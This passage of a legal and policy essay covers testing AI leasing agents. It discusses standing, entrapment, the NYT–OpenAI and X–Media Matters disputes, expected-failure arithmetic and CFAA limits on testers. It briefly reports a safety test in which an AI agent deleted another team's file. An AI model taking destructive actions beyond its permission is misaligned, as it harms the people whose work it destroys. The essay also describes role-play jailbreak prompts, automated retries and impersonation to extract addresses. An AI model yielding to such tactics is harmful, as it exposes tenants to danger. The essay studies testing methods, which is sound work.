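A fair housing group would often prefer to sue in its own name, because its testers may move away or lose interest, and a single tester's experience covers only a small part of a landlord's conduct. For decades, many groups claimed the same injury as HOME, citing the money and staff time they had spent responding to discrimination.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) made this much harder. Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the agency's decisions to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They said the decisions had forced them to pay for their own studies, write petitions and educate the public, which left less money for other work. The justices unanimously ruled that they had no standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way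 into standing," because otherwise any group could challenge any policy it disliked by spending a dollar to oppose it.

Kavanaugh read *Havens* narrowly but did not overrule it. HOME ran a counseling service in addition to campaigning, and Havens's false information directly interfered with that service. Kavanaugh compared HOME to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods. He called *Havens* "an unusual case" and noted that the Court had been careful not to extend it.

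A fair housing group therefore can't rely on the cost of its tests as an injury. Some courts had already been moving this way. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the Louisiana Fair Housing Action Center lacked standing to sue an apartment complex it had tested, because it had not shown that the time it spent on the matter hurt its other work.

Suppose instead that the group helps tenants find apartments, and a landlord's AI agent keeps telling the group's counselors that nothing is available for their Black clients. The counselors waste hours on the calls and send families to buildings farther away. This is close to HOME's injury as Kavanaugh described it. The group should record those hours separately from the time it spends on testing, since a judge may count only the counseling hours as an injury.

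A research organization that only tests AI systems has a weaker claim to standing, because a faulty leasing agent doesn't interfere with its work and may even give it something to publish. The organization might argue that nobody else has the skill to detect the fault. McRae made a similar argument for housing testers, noting that ordinary victims of steering seldom have the expertise or money to prove it. This is a good reason for Congress to fund testing, but it doesn't establish standing. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Court rejected the argument that a plaintiff must have standing if nobody else does.

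### Four tests of an AI agent

The case most like Coleman's is an AI leasing agent that tells a Black tester a building is full but tells her white partner about two vacancies. If race explains the difference, the Black tester can point to both false information and discrimination, and she could probably sue in federal court. Her partner could testify but not sue as a tester. If the agent wrongly told both testers the building was full, neither could sue under section 804(d), because it covers only false statements made because of race or another listed trait.

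Chance makes this case harder than Coleman's. Havens gave her the same false answer four times, but an AI agent may make the mistake only occasionally. Suppose it wrongly tells 6 percent of Black renters and 2 percent of white renters that nothing is available. If the bias only adds to the errors that everyone faces, it accounts for about two-thirds of the false answers to Black renters:

(6 − 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 67 percent

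A Black tester who got a false answer could then say that race probably explained it, which would meet the usual standard of proof in a civil case. But if the rates were 6 and 4 percent, bias would account for only a third of the false answers given to Black testers. The group could prove that the agent discriminates but not that any particular tester was a victim. A tester might argue that facing worse odds because of her race is itself an injury. That argument is sensible, but it goes beyond what the Court decided in *Havens*, where the landlord had actually lied to the tester.

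A tester who is insulted has a stronger case if the insult concerns race. The Fair Housing Act also bans statements about a rental that indicate a racial preference, and a tester who receives one suffers the indignity directly. In one New York case, a real estate broker allegedly told a Black tester that a housing development was "not wonderful for everybody" and had few residents of "ethnic color." The broker agreed to give up her license and pay two Black testers $2,000 each. Because the case settled, it is better evidence of the risk to a landlord than of the law.

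If the agent merely calls the tester an idiot, she probably has no federal case, because no federal civil rights law forbids general rudeness. She also couldn't easily compare the insult to defamation, because defamation requires a third person to receive the statement, and the agent wrote only to her.

An agent that leaks a fictitious person's data may have a serious fault without injuring anyone. Suppose a tester invents a renter named Maria Lopez and gives the agent a made-up income and eviction story. A week later, the agent repeats both to another tester. Disclosing private information is one of the traditional harms that the Court listed in *TransUnion*, but Maria Lopez doesn't exist, and the testers have revealed nothing about themselves. They also can't rely on the danger to real renters, because a plaintiff has to face the danger herself. The first tester would have a better case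 if she had given the agent her own telephone number and it had passed the number on. Real renters whose information had leaked could also sue, though they may never find out about the leak.

The hardest case to take to court is a failed safety test that no law covers, such as the Gray Swan test in which an agent deleted another team's file. The file was part of the test, so nobody lost anything, and no federal statute requires an AI agent to ask before deleting a file. A tester who sued would be seeking an advisory opinion on the software, which federal courts don't give.

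If the agent deleted a customer's real accounts, she would have an ordinary financial loss and might sue for breach of contract or negligence. These are state-law claims, and a federal court can generally hear them only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

### Tests that a program runs

In each of these cases, the tester might be a program. A program can't sue and has no dignity for a landlord to offend, so the only possible plaintiffs are the people and organizations behind it.

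The question is easiest when a Black woman uses her own software agent to ask about apartments under her own name. If a landlord's agent infers her race and tells her software that the building is full, the lie is meant for her, as it would be if a human assistant had called for her. It shouldn't matter that she is a tester, since it didn't matter for Coleman.

The victim is harder to identify when a fair housing group's program invents 400 renters, gives half of them typically Black names and stores the replies in a spreadsheet. A white employee who reads the spreadsheet learns that the landlord's AI agent discriminates, but the agent has not treated her as inferior. The group could argue that section 804(d) protects "any person," that the Act counts organizations as persons, and that the agent gave the group false information because of the race it inferred. That may satisfy the statute.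 After *TransUnion*, though, a court would also ask what concrete harm the group suffered. Because an organization can't feel humiliated, the group would have to show damage to its counseling or other services.

The same problem arises when a group assigns names at random and a white tester writes under a Black-sounding one. If she receives a false answer intended for a Black renter, she has a weaker claim to have suffered the indignity Herbig described. The test that produces the best evidence of discrimination may therefore leave nobody able to sue.

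A group could avoid this by testing in two stages. It could first use a program and randomly assigned names to check for a gap, then have Black and white testers make inquiries under their own names. If the agent lies to Black renters most of the time, a few testers would be enough. If it lies to them 6 percent of the time, the group would need about 17 inquiries from Black testers, on average, to get one false answer. The group would then have a plaintiff, and the program's results would be evidence that the false answer was probably not an accident.

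### Routes without federal standing

The rules of standing discussed so far bind only federal courts. The Fair Housing Act also lets private plaintiffs sue in state courts, and some states allow suits by people who couldn't show an injury under *TransUnion*. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, devoted a chapter of its paper on standing to defending against "no-injury" suits in state courts, so business groups evidently take such suits seriously. A landlord can often move a case under a federal law to federal court, but if he then persuades the judge that the tester has no standing there, the judge must normally send the case back to state court. But some state courts require much the same injury as federal ones, so a group has to check the local rule before it chooses where to sue.

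A tester can also complain to HUD. In 1982 HUD could do little more than try to negotiate a settlement, and it had to leave many complaints to state agencies. Congress strengthened HUD's powers in 1988, and the department can now bring charges before an administrative judge. Testers have won damages this way too. But HUD, like a licensing board, decides how hard to pursue a complaint.

The US attorney general can sue over a pattern of housing discrimination without showing that the government suffered an injury like Coleman's. The Justice Department also runs its own tests. Herbig coordinated about 1,500 of them in her sixteen years there, and the department sued on her behalf in the case where she won $2,000. A private group that finds a biased leasing agent could give the department its records and suggest that it repeat the test. The government would then have its own evidence and wouldn't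 need to rely on the group's.

State attorneys general are often a better choice when the fault isn't discrimination. If a company promises to keep renters' information private and its agent repeats Maria Lopez's eviction to a stranger, the state may be able to sue over the broken promise under its consumer protection law. It would matter much less that Lopez doesn't exist, because the state would be acting for real customers who received the same promise. Pennsylvania has a similar advantage in its suit against Character.AI.

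None of these officials can do much about the deleted file unless the company has broken some law. Congress could pass a law requiring AI agents to ask before destroying other people's work. But it could not give every American the right to collect $100 from a developer whose agent fails a test. The majority in *TransUnion* considered a similar hypothetical law about pollution and concluded that people who had suffered no harm couldn't sue under it in federal court. Congress would have to have a public agency enforce the law, or limit private suits to people who had lost something.

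## When probing an agent is entrapment

A company whose AI agent fails a test may object that the tester caused the failure. In an American criminal trial, a similar objection, the entrapment defense, can lead to an acquittal. The objection has little legal force against a private tester, but it can still be fair, because a failure that only a tester would provoke is weak evidence of how the agent treats customers.

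### The defense in criminal law

Entrapment is "a complete defense to a criminal charge," according to a US Justice Department text that z515 reposts in *Entrapment*. It requires that government agents induced the crime and that the defendant was not predisposed to commit it. An undercover officer who buys drugs from a working dealer hasn't entrapped him, because the dealer would have sold to anyone.

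Joseph Sherman was seeing a doctor for drug addiction when he met another patient, who was secretly a government informer. The informer said the treatment wasn't helping him and asked Sherman to find him drugs. Sherman put him off at first, but gave in after several more requests. At trial the government pointed to Sherman's two earlier drug convictions, five and nine years old. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the new conviction. Officers had found no drugs in Sherman's apartment, and he seemed to have made no profit from the informer.

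The Court went further in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines of photographs of naked boys while they were still legal. After Congress banned such material, two government agencies wrote to him for 26 months in the names of five invented organizations and a pen pal. Some letters framed buying it as a stand against censorship. Jacobson finally ordered a magazine, and the government prosecuted him. By five votes to four, the justices reversed his conviction, because the government hadn't proved that he was predisposed to break the law before it started writing to him.

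Both decisions used the subjective test, under which a court considers whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Four justices in *Sherman* preferred an objective test, which some states have since adopted. A court applying it ignores the defendant's character and considers whether the government's conduct would have tempted an ordinary law-abiding person. If an officer offered a career smuggler a million dollars to carry a parcel across the border, the smuggler might have a good defense under the objective test but would probably lose under the subjective one.

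Neither test protects a landlord whom a private tester sues. The landlord faces a claim for damages or a court order, not a criminal charge, and the tester doesn't work for the government. Even in a criminal case, a defendant generally can't use the entrapment defense if a private citizen talked him into the crime. American courts developed the defense to stop the government from creating crimes in order to punish them, and a fair housing group can't send anyone to prison.

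Government testers have to be a little more careful. The investigator who questioned the Character.AI chatbot worked for Pennsylvania, but the state asked a court to stop the company's conduct, not to convict anyone. Some state courts do allow an entrapment defense when a board tries to revoke a professional license. The defense is mainly American, as the philosophers Hill, McLeod and Tanyi note in their encyclopedia entry *Entrapment*. Courts in some other countries stop the trial or exclude the evidence instead.

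### A definition that includes private testers

A private tester can still do something that deserves the name. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017), in *The Concept of Entrapment*, offer a definition that covers journalists and other private citizens as well as the police. On their account, one person entraps another if:

1. she plans for him to commit an act;
2. the act is criminal, immoral, embarrassing or socially frowned upon;
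3. she gets him to do it by soliciting, persuading or inciting him;
4. she intends there to be evidence that links him to the act;
5. she intends that she or someone else will be able to prosecute or expose him for it.

They deliberately leave open whether entrapment is wrong, just as calling an act a killing rather than a murder leaves open whether it was justified.

Most civil rights tests don't meet the third condition. Hill and colleagues distinguish between giving someone an opportunity and encouraging him to take it. A police officer who leaves a wallet on the pavement only gives passersby an opportunity to steal. If she tells one of them, "You could steal that!", she is encouraging him to do it. A Black tester who asks to see an apartment gives the landlord an opportunity to discriminate, but she asks him only to show her the apartment. By contrast, a tester who presses a leasing agent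 to say which tenants the landlord would rather not have is asking for the statement she plans to complain about.

Lying about one's identity doesn't make a test entrapment under this definition, because deception isn't one of the five conditions. A plainclothes detective can ask a stranger to sell her drugs without telling him anything false. Deception may still be wrong for other reasons.

The definition of entrapment fits AI agents awkwardly, because it requires one party to influence another's will by talking to them. The tester talks only to the software. The landlord chose the product, approved its instructions and put it online before she arrived, so she influenced none of those decisions. No prompt, however devious, strictly entraps the landlord.

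Suppose a tester presses a leasing clerk for an hour until he says something racist. The clerk might say that she trapped him, but his employer would more naturally say that she produced a misleading picture of the office, since no renter spends an hour pressing a clerk like that. Similarly, when a company that runs an AI agent complains of entrapment, it is mostly objecting that the test is poor evidence of how the agent treats ordinary users.

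### The complaint, premise by premise

The company's argument has two premises about what happened and one about what follows:

1. The tester induced the failure.
2. It would not have occurred otherwise.
3. A failure that a tester induced, and that would not have occurred otherwise, should not count against the company.

The strength of an entrapment objection depends on what the tester typed. Suppose a tester is probing an AI leasing agent in Illinois, where state law forbids landlords from rejecting renters because they have a housing voucher.

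Suppose a tester asks a plain question, "Do you accept Housing Choice Vouchers?", and the agent says no. She has not induced anything, because every voucher holder has to ask this. The second premise is true only trivially, in that this particular refusal would not have happened if she hadn't written. Hill and colleagues explain that legal scholars disagree about whether entrapment concerns the particular act or the kind of act. When the test is of a product, entrapment has to concern the kind of act, or a company could dismiss every test on the ground that the tester ran it. Real renters who ask the same question will presumably get the same refusal.

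**A persistent customer.** This time the agent replies that it will check with the office. The tester asks four more times, explains that her voucher is about to expire and begs for a straight answer. The agent then writes that the owner prefers tenants who pay their own rent. Her pressure helped produce this reply, and in *Sherman* repeated requests counted in the defendant's favor. But a renter with an expiring voucher may well ask five times, so the second premise is probably false. The third is weak here too, because the landlord put the agent there to deal with the public, some of whom are pushy. The landlord also has less at stake than the defendant in *Sherman*, a sick man who faced prison. He only has to correct his software and perhaps pay for the harm it did.

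**A prompt built to break safeguards.** The tester pastes in a page of text telling the agent to play a bigoted landlord in a film set in 1955. A program tries 300 variations until one produces a racial slur. Here the first two premises are true, and whether the slur should count depends on what the tester says about it. She would mislead people by reporting that the agent insults Black renters, but she could truthfully report that its safeguards failed on the 300th attempt. That failure matters if the developer advertised that nobody could break them.

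The second premise therefore matters more for AI agents than it does for Hill and colleagues, who leave it out of their definition of entrapment. In their example, an officer talks a man into a crime. An experienced criminal was waiting to talk him into the same crime, but saw the officer coming and ran away. The man would have committed the crime anyway, but under their definition the officer still entrapped him. Someone choosing a leasing agent hardly cares whether a tester coaxed the agent, as long as real renters would have met the same failure.

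A tester can also adapt the objective test by sending the same prompt to several competing agents. If they all fail, she has found a general weakness of such products and should not single out one company. If only one fails, that company can't claim that any agent would have failed. Hill and colleagues describe the law-abiding person in the objective test as someone of roughly average virtue, so the fair comparison is with typical competitors, not the best one.

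### OpenAI and the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission. The Times attached more than 100 pages of examples of the models allegedly reproducing its work. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit and said the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products."

According to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results*, OpenAI said the Times had exploited a bug, made tens of thousands of attempts and fed in specific articles to get verbatim passages back. It wasn't accusing anyone of breaking into its computers. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way," the company told the court. It also said that the prompts broke its terms of use, which raises a separate question about permission.

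The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying. In March the Times told the court that it had needed only the first few words or sentences of an article to get the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

Both accounts could be true. A publisher that made tens of thousands of attempts might have tried the same few articles over and over, in which case each success was a rare accident, or it might have tried tens of thousands of articles once each. If it tried 30,000 articles once each and got 100 near copies, it succeeded only once in 300 attempts, but anyone who typed the opening of one of those 100 articles might get the rest of it. The number of attempts is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how she divided them among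 the articles.

What the Times was trying to prove also matters. A contrived prompt can provide excellent evidence that a model learned from an article, since the model is very unlikely to produce a thousand words of it by chance. For this purpose, OpenAI's most serious allegation is that the Times fed in the articles, because a model can repeat text from a prompt without having trained on it. Even without that problem, the response to a contrived prompt doesn't show much about whether ordinary readers use ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper.

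The Times originally also accused OpenAI of contributing to copyright infringement by users of its products. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let key parts of the case continue and cited the numerous examples of output, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). So the examples were enough to get the Times past the first stage of the lawsuit, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

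The claim about users failed for an unrelated reason. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that a company is liable for contributing to other people's infringement only if it intended to. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can show this intent in only two ways, by proving either that the company actively induced the infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. The second way is ruled out for ChatGPT, which obviously has lawful uses.

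The Times gave up the claim in June, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). On August 6, 2026, Stein dismissed it with prejudice, so the Times can't bring it again. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory infringement theories against Microsoft. The blog quotes his order in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

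Stein dismissed the claim in August because the Times had agreed to drop it, not because he found that anyone had manipulated ChatGPT, so the order doesn't support OpenAI's hacking argument. The main dispute, over whether training on the articles was fair use, was still awaiting a ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

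Meanwhile the Times has obtained better evidence about ordinary users than its own prompts could supply. OpenAI had to turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. It objected that this invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case, and it gives its side in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of output from before it began filtering out copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those records matter because a test run today can't show what the models did without the filter.

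In July, the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

### X and Media Matters

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, makes a similar complaint about a test of its advertising. On November 16, 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors American media, published an article with screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other companies next to pro-Nazi posts. X says all the companies in the article except Oracle then stopped advertising on the site. X sued Media Matters four days after the article appeared.

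X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) describes the test using the company's own records. Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old, because X filters the ads that newer accounts see. The account followed only 30 others, compared with 219 for a typical active user, and all 30 belonged either to big advertisers or to people known for extreme posts. When this didn't produce ads next to extreme posts, Media Matters allegedly scrolled and refreshed the page until the account was getting 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. The article mentioned none of this, and the screenshots left out the surrounding posts.

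The most suspicious of these steps was following only advertisers and extremists, because it changed what the account saw, and hardly any real user would have such a feed. Using an older account made the test more realistic, since most X users are not new. Refreshing the page gave Media Matters more chances to see a bad pairing but didn't make any single ad more likely to appear in one.

Media Matters replied that X has never denied that the pairings occurred. Media Matters' *Complaint* (2025), filed in its own suit against X, adds that Media Matters used the platform as X's terms allow. It also notes that X had announced new controls for advertisers in August 2023, which X's chief executive said would offer "a new level of protection." The screenshots are good evidence that these controls could fail, and an advertiser who had heard that promise would reasonably want to know that.

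Media Matters' findings are not evidence that ads commonly appeared next to pro-Nazi content on X. Its headline said that X "has been placing ads" next to such content, which many readers would take to mean that it happened regularly. If X's account of the method is accurate, Media Matters should have explained how it set up the feed.

X's statistics don't show how common the problem was. X says that the pairings in the article made up 0.0000009090909 percent of that day's ad impressions, or about one in 110 million, but this figure appears to cover only the examples that Media Matters published, not every ad next to an extremist post. X also says that 99 percent of its measured ad placements in 2023 were next to content that met an industry safety standard, which leaves up to one in 100 that were not. That is about a million times the first figure and probably much too high, since the standard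 also excludes things like pornography and piracy. An advertiser would want a number somewhere between the two, and only X has the data to calculate it.

No court has resolved the dispute over the method. A federal judge in Texas let X's suit against Media Matters go forward in 2024, and Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) attacks that decision at length. A schedule on PacerMonitor listed a jury trial for February 2026. But *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in April the judge was still deciding which documents Media Matters had to produce, and that he ordered it to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process.

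Media Matters says the case has already cost it millions of dollars. X's subsidiaries have also sued it in Ireland and Singapore, and Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked those suits. Texas, Missouri and the Federal Trade Commission also opened investigations of the group. Federal judges blocked all three as probable retaliation for its speech, and the commission withdrew its demand for documents in April 2026, according to ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The ACLU supported Media Matters in that case.

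Other judges have been less receptive to X. In September 2026 an appeals court heard its claims against two nonprofits that had collected tweets to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge doubted the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. That view would help Media Matters if other courts shared it, although X can answer that a true screenshot may still give a false impression.

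### Expected failures

OpenAI and X both argue, in effect, that the failure would hardly ever happen without the tester. In criminal law, the court would ask about the defendant's predisposition. Software has no character to examine, but the number of failures that real users will meet can be estimated. For any kind of input:

expected failures = how often the input occurs in real use × failure rate on that input

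Suppose an AI agent has a million ordinary conversations a day and fails in one out of every 20,000:

1,000,000 × 1/20,000 = 50 failures a day

That is more than 18,000 failures a year, even though someone who tried the agent a hundred times would probably think it worked perfectly.

Now suppose a tester writes a strange prompt on which the agent also fails once in 20,000 attempts. If one real conversation in a million contains this prompt, the agent will receive it once a day and fail on it about once every 55 years. If only the tester would ever write it, no customer will see the failure. The failure rate is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether customers have a problem.

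The three inputs from the leasing example might compare as follows for a large developer whose agent has a million conversations a day. The figures are invented.

| Input | Times a day | Failure rate | Expected failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 20,000 | 0.25% | 50 |
| Persistent customer | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Prompt built to break safeguards | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

Publishing only the failure rates would make the least common problem look by far the worst. Testing only plain questions would miss half of the failures that matter most, because the agent handles persistent customers badly, even though they are rare. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each failure does. Revealing one renter's bank details could be worse than giving fifty renters the wrong parking fee.

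An outside tester can measure how often an agent fails on a given input, but she usually has to guess how often that input occurs in ordinary use. She may also struggle to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 20,000 conversations, she would need about 60,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 conversations, her chance is about 5 percent.

The company's records are much better for this purpose, though even they have limits. Suppose the Times searched its 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found no copied articles. By a standard rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*:

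3 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1 in about 6.7 million

OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. Even if each of them had only one conversation, there could still be up to 150 copied articles a week. That would be a tiny share of ChatGPT use, so OpenAI could fairly call the newspaper's examples unrepresentative, but it could not say that other users never get copied articles.

A company that says "normal people" don't use its product in a certain way is making a claim about how often an input occurs. The company has the records and the tester doesn't, so it should have to support the claim with figures, publicly or at least to a court or regulator. If it doesn't, its claim deserves no more trust than a tester's guess.

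### Restricting tests to what benign users might send

A tester who can't see the company's records could agree to use only inputs that an ordinary, well-meaning user might send, which would make her results harder to dismiss as contrived. But someone has to decide which inputs qualify, and the obvious rules don't work well.

In an informal proposal, *An actually good realism constraint for honeypots using seeds* (2025), Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger rejects the rule that an input only has to look realistic. A computer log with timestamps to the millisecond looks realistic, but a tester who can choose every digit may find a combination that triggers bad behavior and that no user would ever send.

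Requiring each input to be statistically likely doesn't work either, because almost any particular message is extremely unlikely, including the ones real users send. Roger gives the example of AdvBench, a set of short harmful requests that researchers often use in tests. He showed a language model a few of them and had it estimate the probability of another. The estimate was about one in a billion, even though the request was typical of the set.

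His solution is to limit how many inputs the tester can choose from. He would train a second model to write messages like those of benign users. This simulator would turn each seed, a number, into one particular message. If the real agent receives a million messages a day, the tester may use only the seeds from one to a million. She can search the resulting messages by any method, but she can't add her own. If the simulator is accurate, she will find a failure among them about as often as one occurs in a day of real use.

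Reading a million messages would take too long, so Roger suggests splitting the seed in two. One number from 1 to 1,000 determines the first half of the message and another determines the second half. There are still a million combinations, but the tester can read the 1,000 openings, pick the one most likely to lead to a failure, and then read only its 1,000 endings. She reads 2,000 pieces of text instead of a million messages, and any failure she finds still comes from the permitted set.

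This is a clever way to let testers search without letting them cheat, but Roger reports no experiments with it. He admits that a perfect simulator is somewhat unrealistic. The simulator's errors would matter most for unusual messages, which are also the most likely to cause rare failures. A successful search also shows only that the set contains a failure, not how many it contains, so the tester can't put the result straight into the formula for expected failures.

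Outside testers also lack the customer conversations needed to train a simulator. As a rougher substitute, a fair housing group could ask the renters it counsels for copies of their real inquiries, remove the personal details and fix a list of 2,000 messages before testing. Its testers could then search the list for the messages most likely to cause trouble, but would not be allowed to write new ones. A landlord couldn't say that the group had made up the questions, though he could still object that renters who seek counseling are not typical.

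### Attackers are users too

Roger leaves out deliberate attacks because he wants to know how models behave with benign users. The main objection to applying this restriction everywhere is that some real users are not benign. A man looking for his former wife's new address won't give up when a leasing agent refuses to tell him. He may pretend to be her brother, the police or a delivery company. A test that included only well-meaning renters would miss this danger.

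Attackers also make a low failure rate less reassuring, because they can keep trying. If a prompt works once in 20,000 attempts, a program that sends it 20,000 times has a good chance of success:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000 ≈ 63 percent

They can also share what they find. A prompt that nobody used last month may arrive thousands of times a day after someone posts it online, so past records are a poor guide to how often it will occur. This is much less of a problem for ordinary questions, since renters will probably ask about vouchers and parking about as often next month as they did this month.

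Still, the existence of attackers doesn't justify every contrived test, because it also matters whom the failure would hurt. A man who gets an agent to reveal his former wife's address endangers her, though she had no part in the conversation. Someone who spends an hour getting a leasing agent to insult him has mostly gotten the response he wanted. If he publishes the insult as an example of how the agent talks to renters, he is misleading people.

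The dispute between OpenAI and the Times falls somewhere in between. According to OpenAI, the Times hopes to find conversations in which users tried to get around the newspaper's paywall. Those users would have a reason to type the opening of an article and ask for the rest, and the Times would bear the loss. They may not be the "normal people" OpenAI had in mind, but there could be a lot of them, and it should be possible to check this in the records.

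A fair housing group should therefore choose its inputs according to the fault it is looking for. If it wants to know whether a leasing agent offers Black renters fewer tours, it should send the kinds of messages renters actually send. Testing whether the agent protects tenants' addresses requires trying to trick it, and the group's report should say so and give the number of attempts and the skill they required. If an amateur can get an address on the first try, the problem is urgent for every tenant in the building. If it takes a specialist 20,000 tries, the flaw is still worth fixing, but the landlord might first limit how many messages a stranger can send.

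## Who must give permission for a test

A landlord who opens a leasing office to the public has already given a tester all the permission she needs to walk in and ask about an apartment. If the manager guesses what she is doing, he can tell her to leave, and she would be trespassing if she stayed. But she hasn't broken any agreement with him, because she didn't have to sign one to enter.

Online, a renter may have to create an account before making the same inquiry. She gives her name and accepts terms that often forbid false names or automated messages. If they do, a tester using an invented name has broken the terms before she asks her first question. But some AI leasing agents answer emails or text messages from anyone. A renter who texts the number on a sign may never have seen any terms, so testing these agents is much like visiting the office.

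A tester who breaks a website's terms risks prosecution under computer crime law, a lawsuit from the company for breach of contract, or the closure of her account. Prosecution would be the worst outcome but is now the least likely. Account closure is the most likely because it costs the company almost nothing and doesn't require a judge.

### Sandvig v. Barr

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. For years, courts disagreed about whether a person could commit this crime just by breaking the computer owner's written rules.

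Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible subjects. Each fake profile and posting would state that it wasn't real, so that nobody wasted time on it. (Researchers could hardly do this with an AI agent that reads the whole profile, because it would read the warning too.)

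The plan still broke the sites' rules against false information. In June 2016, before running the study, the two researchers and several others sued the government, arguing that the Act violated their right to free speech. The government replied that they faced no real threat of prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible," though he didn't expect one.

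In March 2020 Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (renamed *Sandvig v. Barr* when the attorney general changed) that the research would not be a crime. His opinion depends on the difference between a gate and a rule. A password is a gate because it checks whether a person has the right to enter, and someone who gets around it has accessed the computer without authorization. Wilson and Mislove would log in as any customer does, with passwords for accounts they had created themselves, and would break only the rules about what customers may say.

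The government argued that even a homepage notice with a single condition could count as a barrier. Bates objected that terms of service are long and change often, so they give people poor warning that they are about to commit a crime. He added that the government's reading would have companies writing criminal law, and that it "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction."

Bates noted that breaking a site's terms could still have consequences under other federal and state laws, including civil suits. He didn't decide whether a company can withdraw a visitor's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, so a fair housing group that receives one should get legal advice before it sends another message. He also didn't rule on using false or borrowed business details to pass an identity check, which Wilson had once done on another job site.

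The ruling is reassuring for testers of an AI leasing agent that answers anyone, but less helpful if the agent also serves existing tenants behind a login. A tester who borrowed a tenant's password to see how the agent handles repair requests would be much closer to the conduct that Congress meant to punish.

The researchers, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), appealed even though they had won. ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* explains that the decision was only one judge's opinion and that no court order prevented the government from prosecuting them. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. In that case, a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. The Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason.

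The ACLU regards *Van Buren* as confirming its victory, which is nearly right. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can restrict access or whether a contract can too. A prosecutor could still try to use that unresolved question against a tester.

That is unlikely under the Justice Department's current approach. In 2022 the department announced it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Act. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify charges. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, who says the research policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." A discrimination test, for example, doesn't look for a security flaw. The department can also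 change its policy, and states have their own computer crime laws.

### Lawsuits and closed accounts

A company that sues a tester for breach of contract has to show that she agreed to its terms. This is easier if she clicked to accept them than if they were behind a link at the bottom of the page. To recover much money, it must also show that the breach caused a loss. Answering two hundred test messages may cost a landlord a few dollars in computing. The larger losses come after the tester publishes her findings, when renters or investors may go elsewhere.

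X tried to recover that kind of loss by suing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, in July 2023. The group had used a scraping tool (software that copies posts automatically) and reported that X was leaving harmful content online. X's lawyer accused the group of costing the company potentially tens of millions of dollars in advertising, Courthouse News reported. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which both companies and prosecutors can use.

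Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024, in a ruling that Techdirt welcomed in *Judge Slams Elon Musk For Filing Vexatious SLAPP Suit Against Critic* (2024). A company that sues a critic for defamation must prove that the critic published something false, and often that the critic knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief against X's claims, Breyer held that X couldn't use a contract term against scraping to avoid that standard.

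X appealed. Law360 reported that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages at the hearing in September 2026. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

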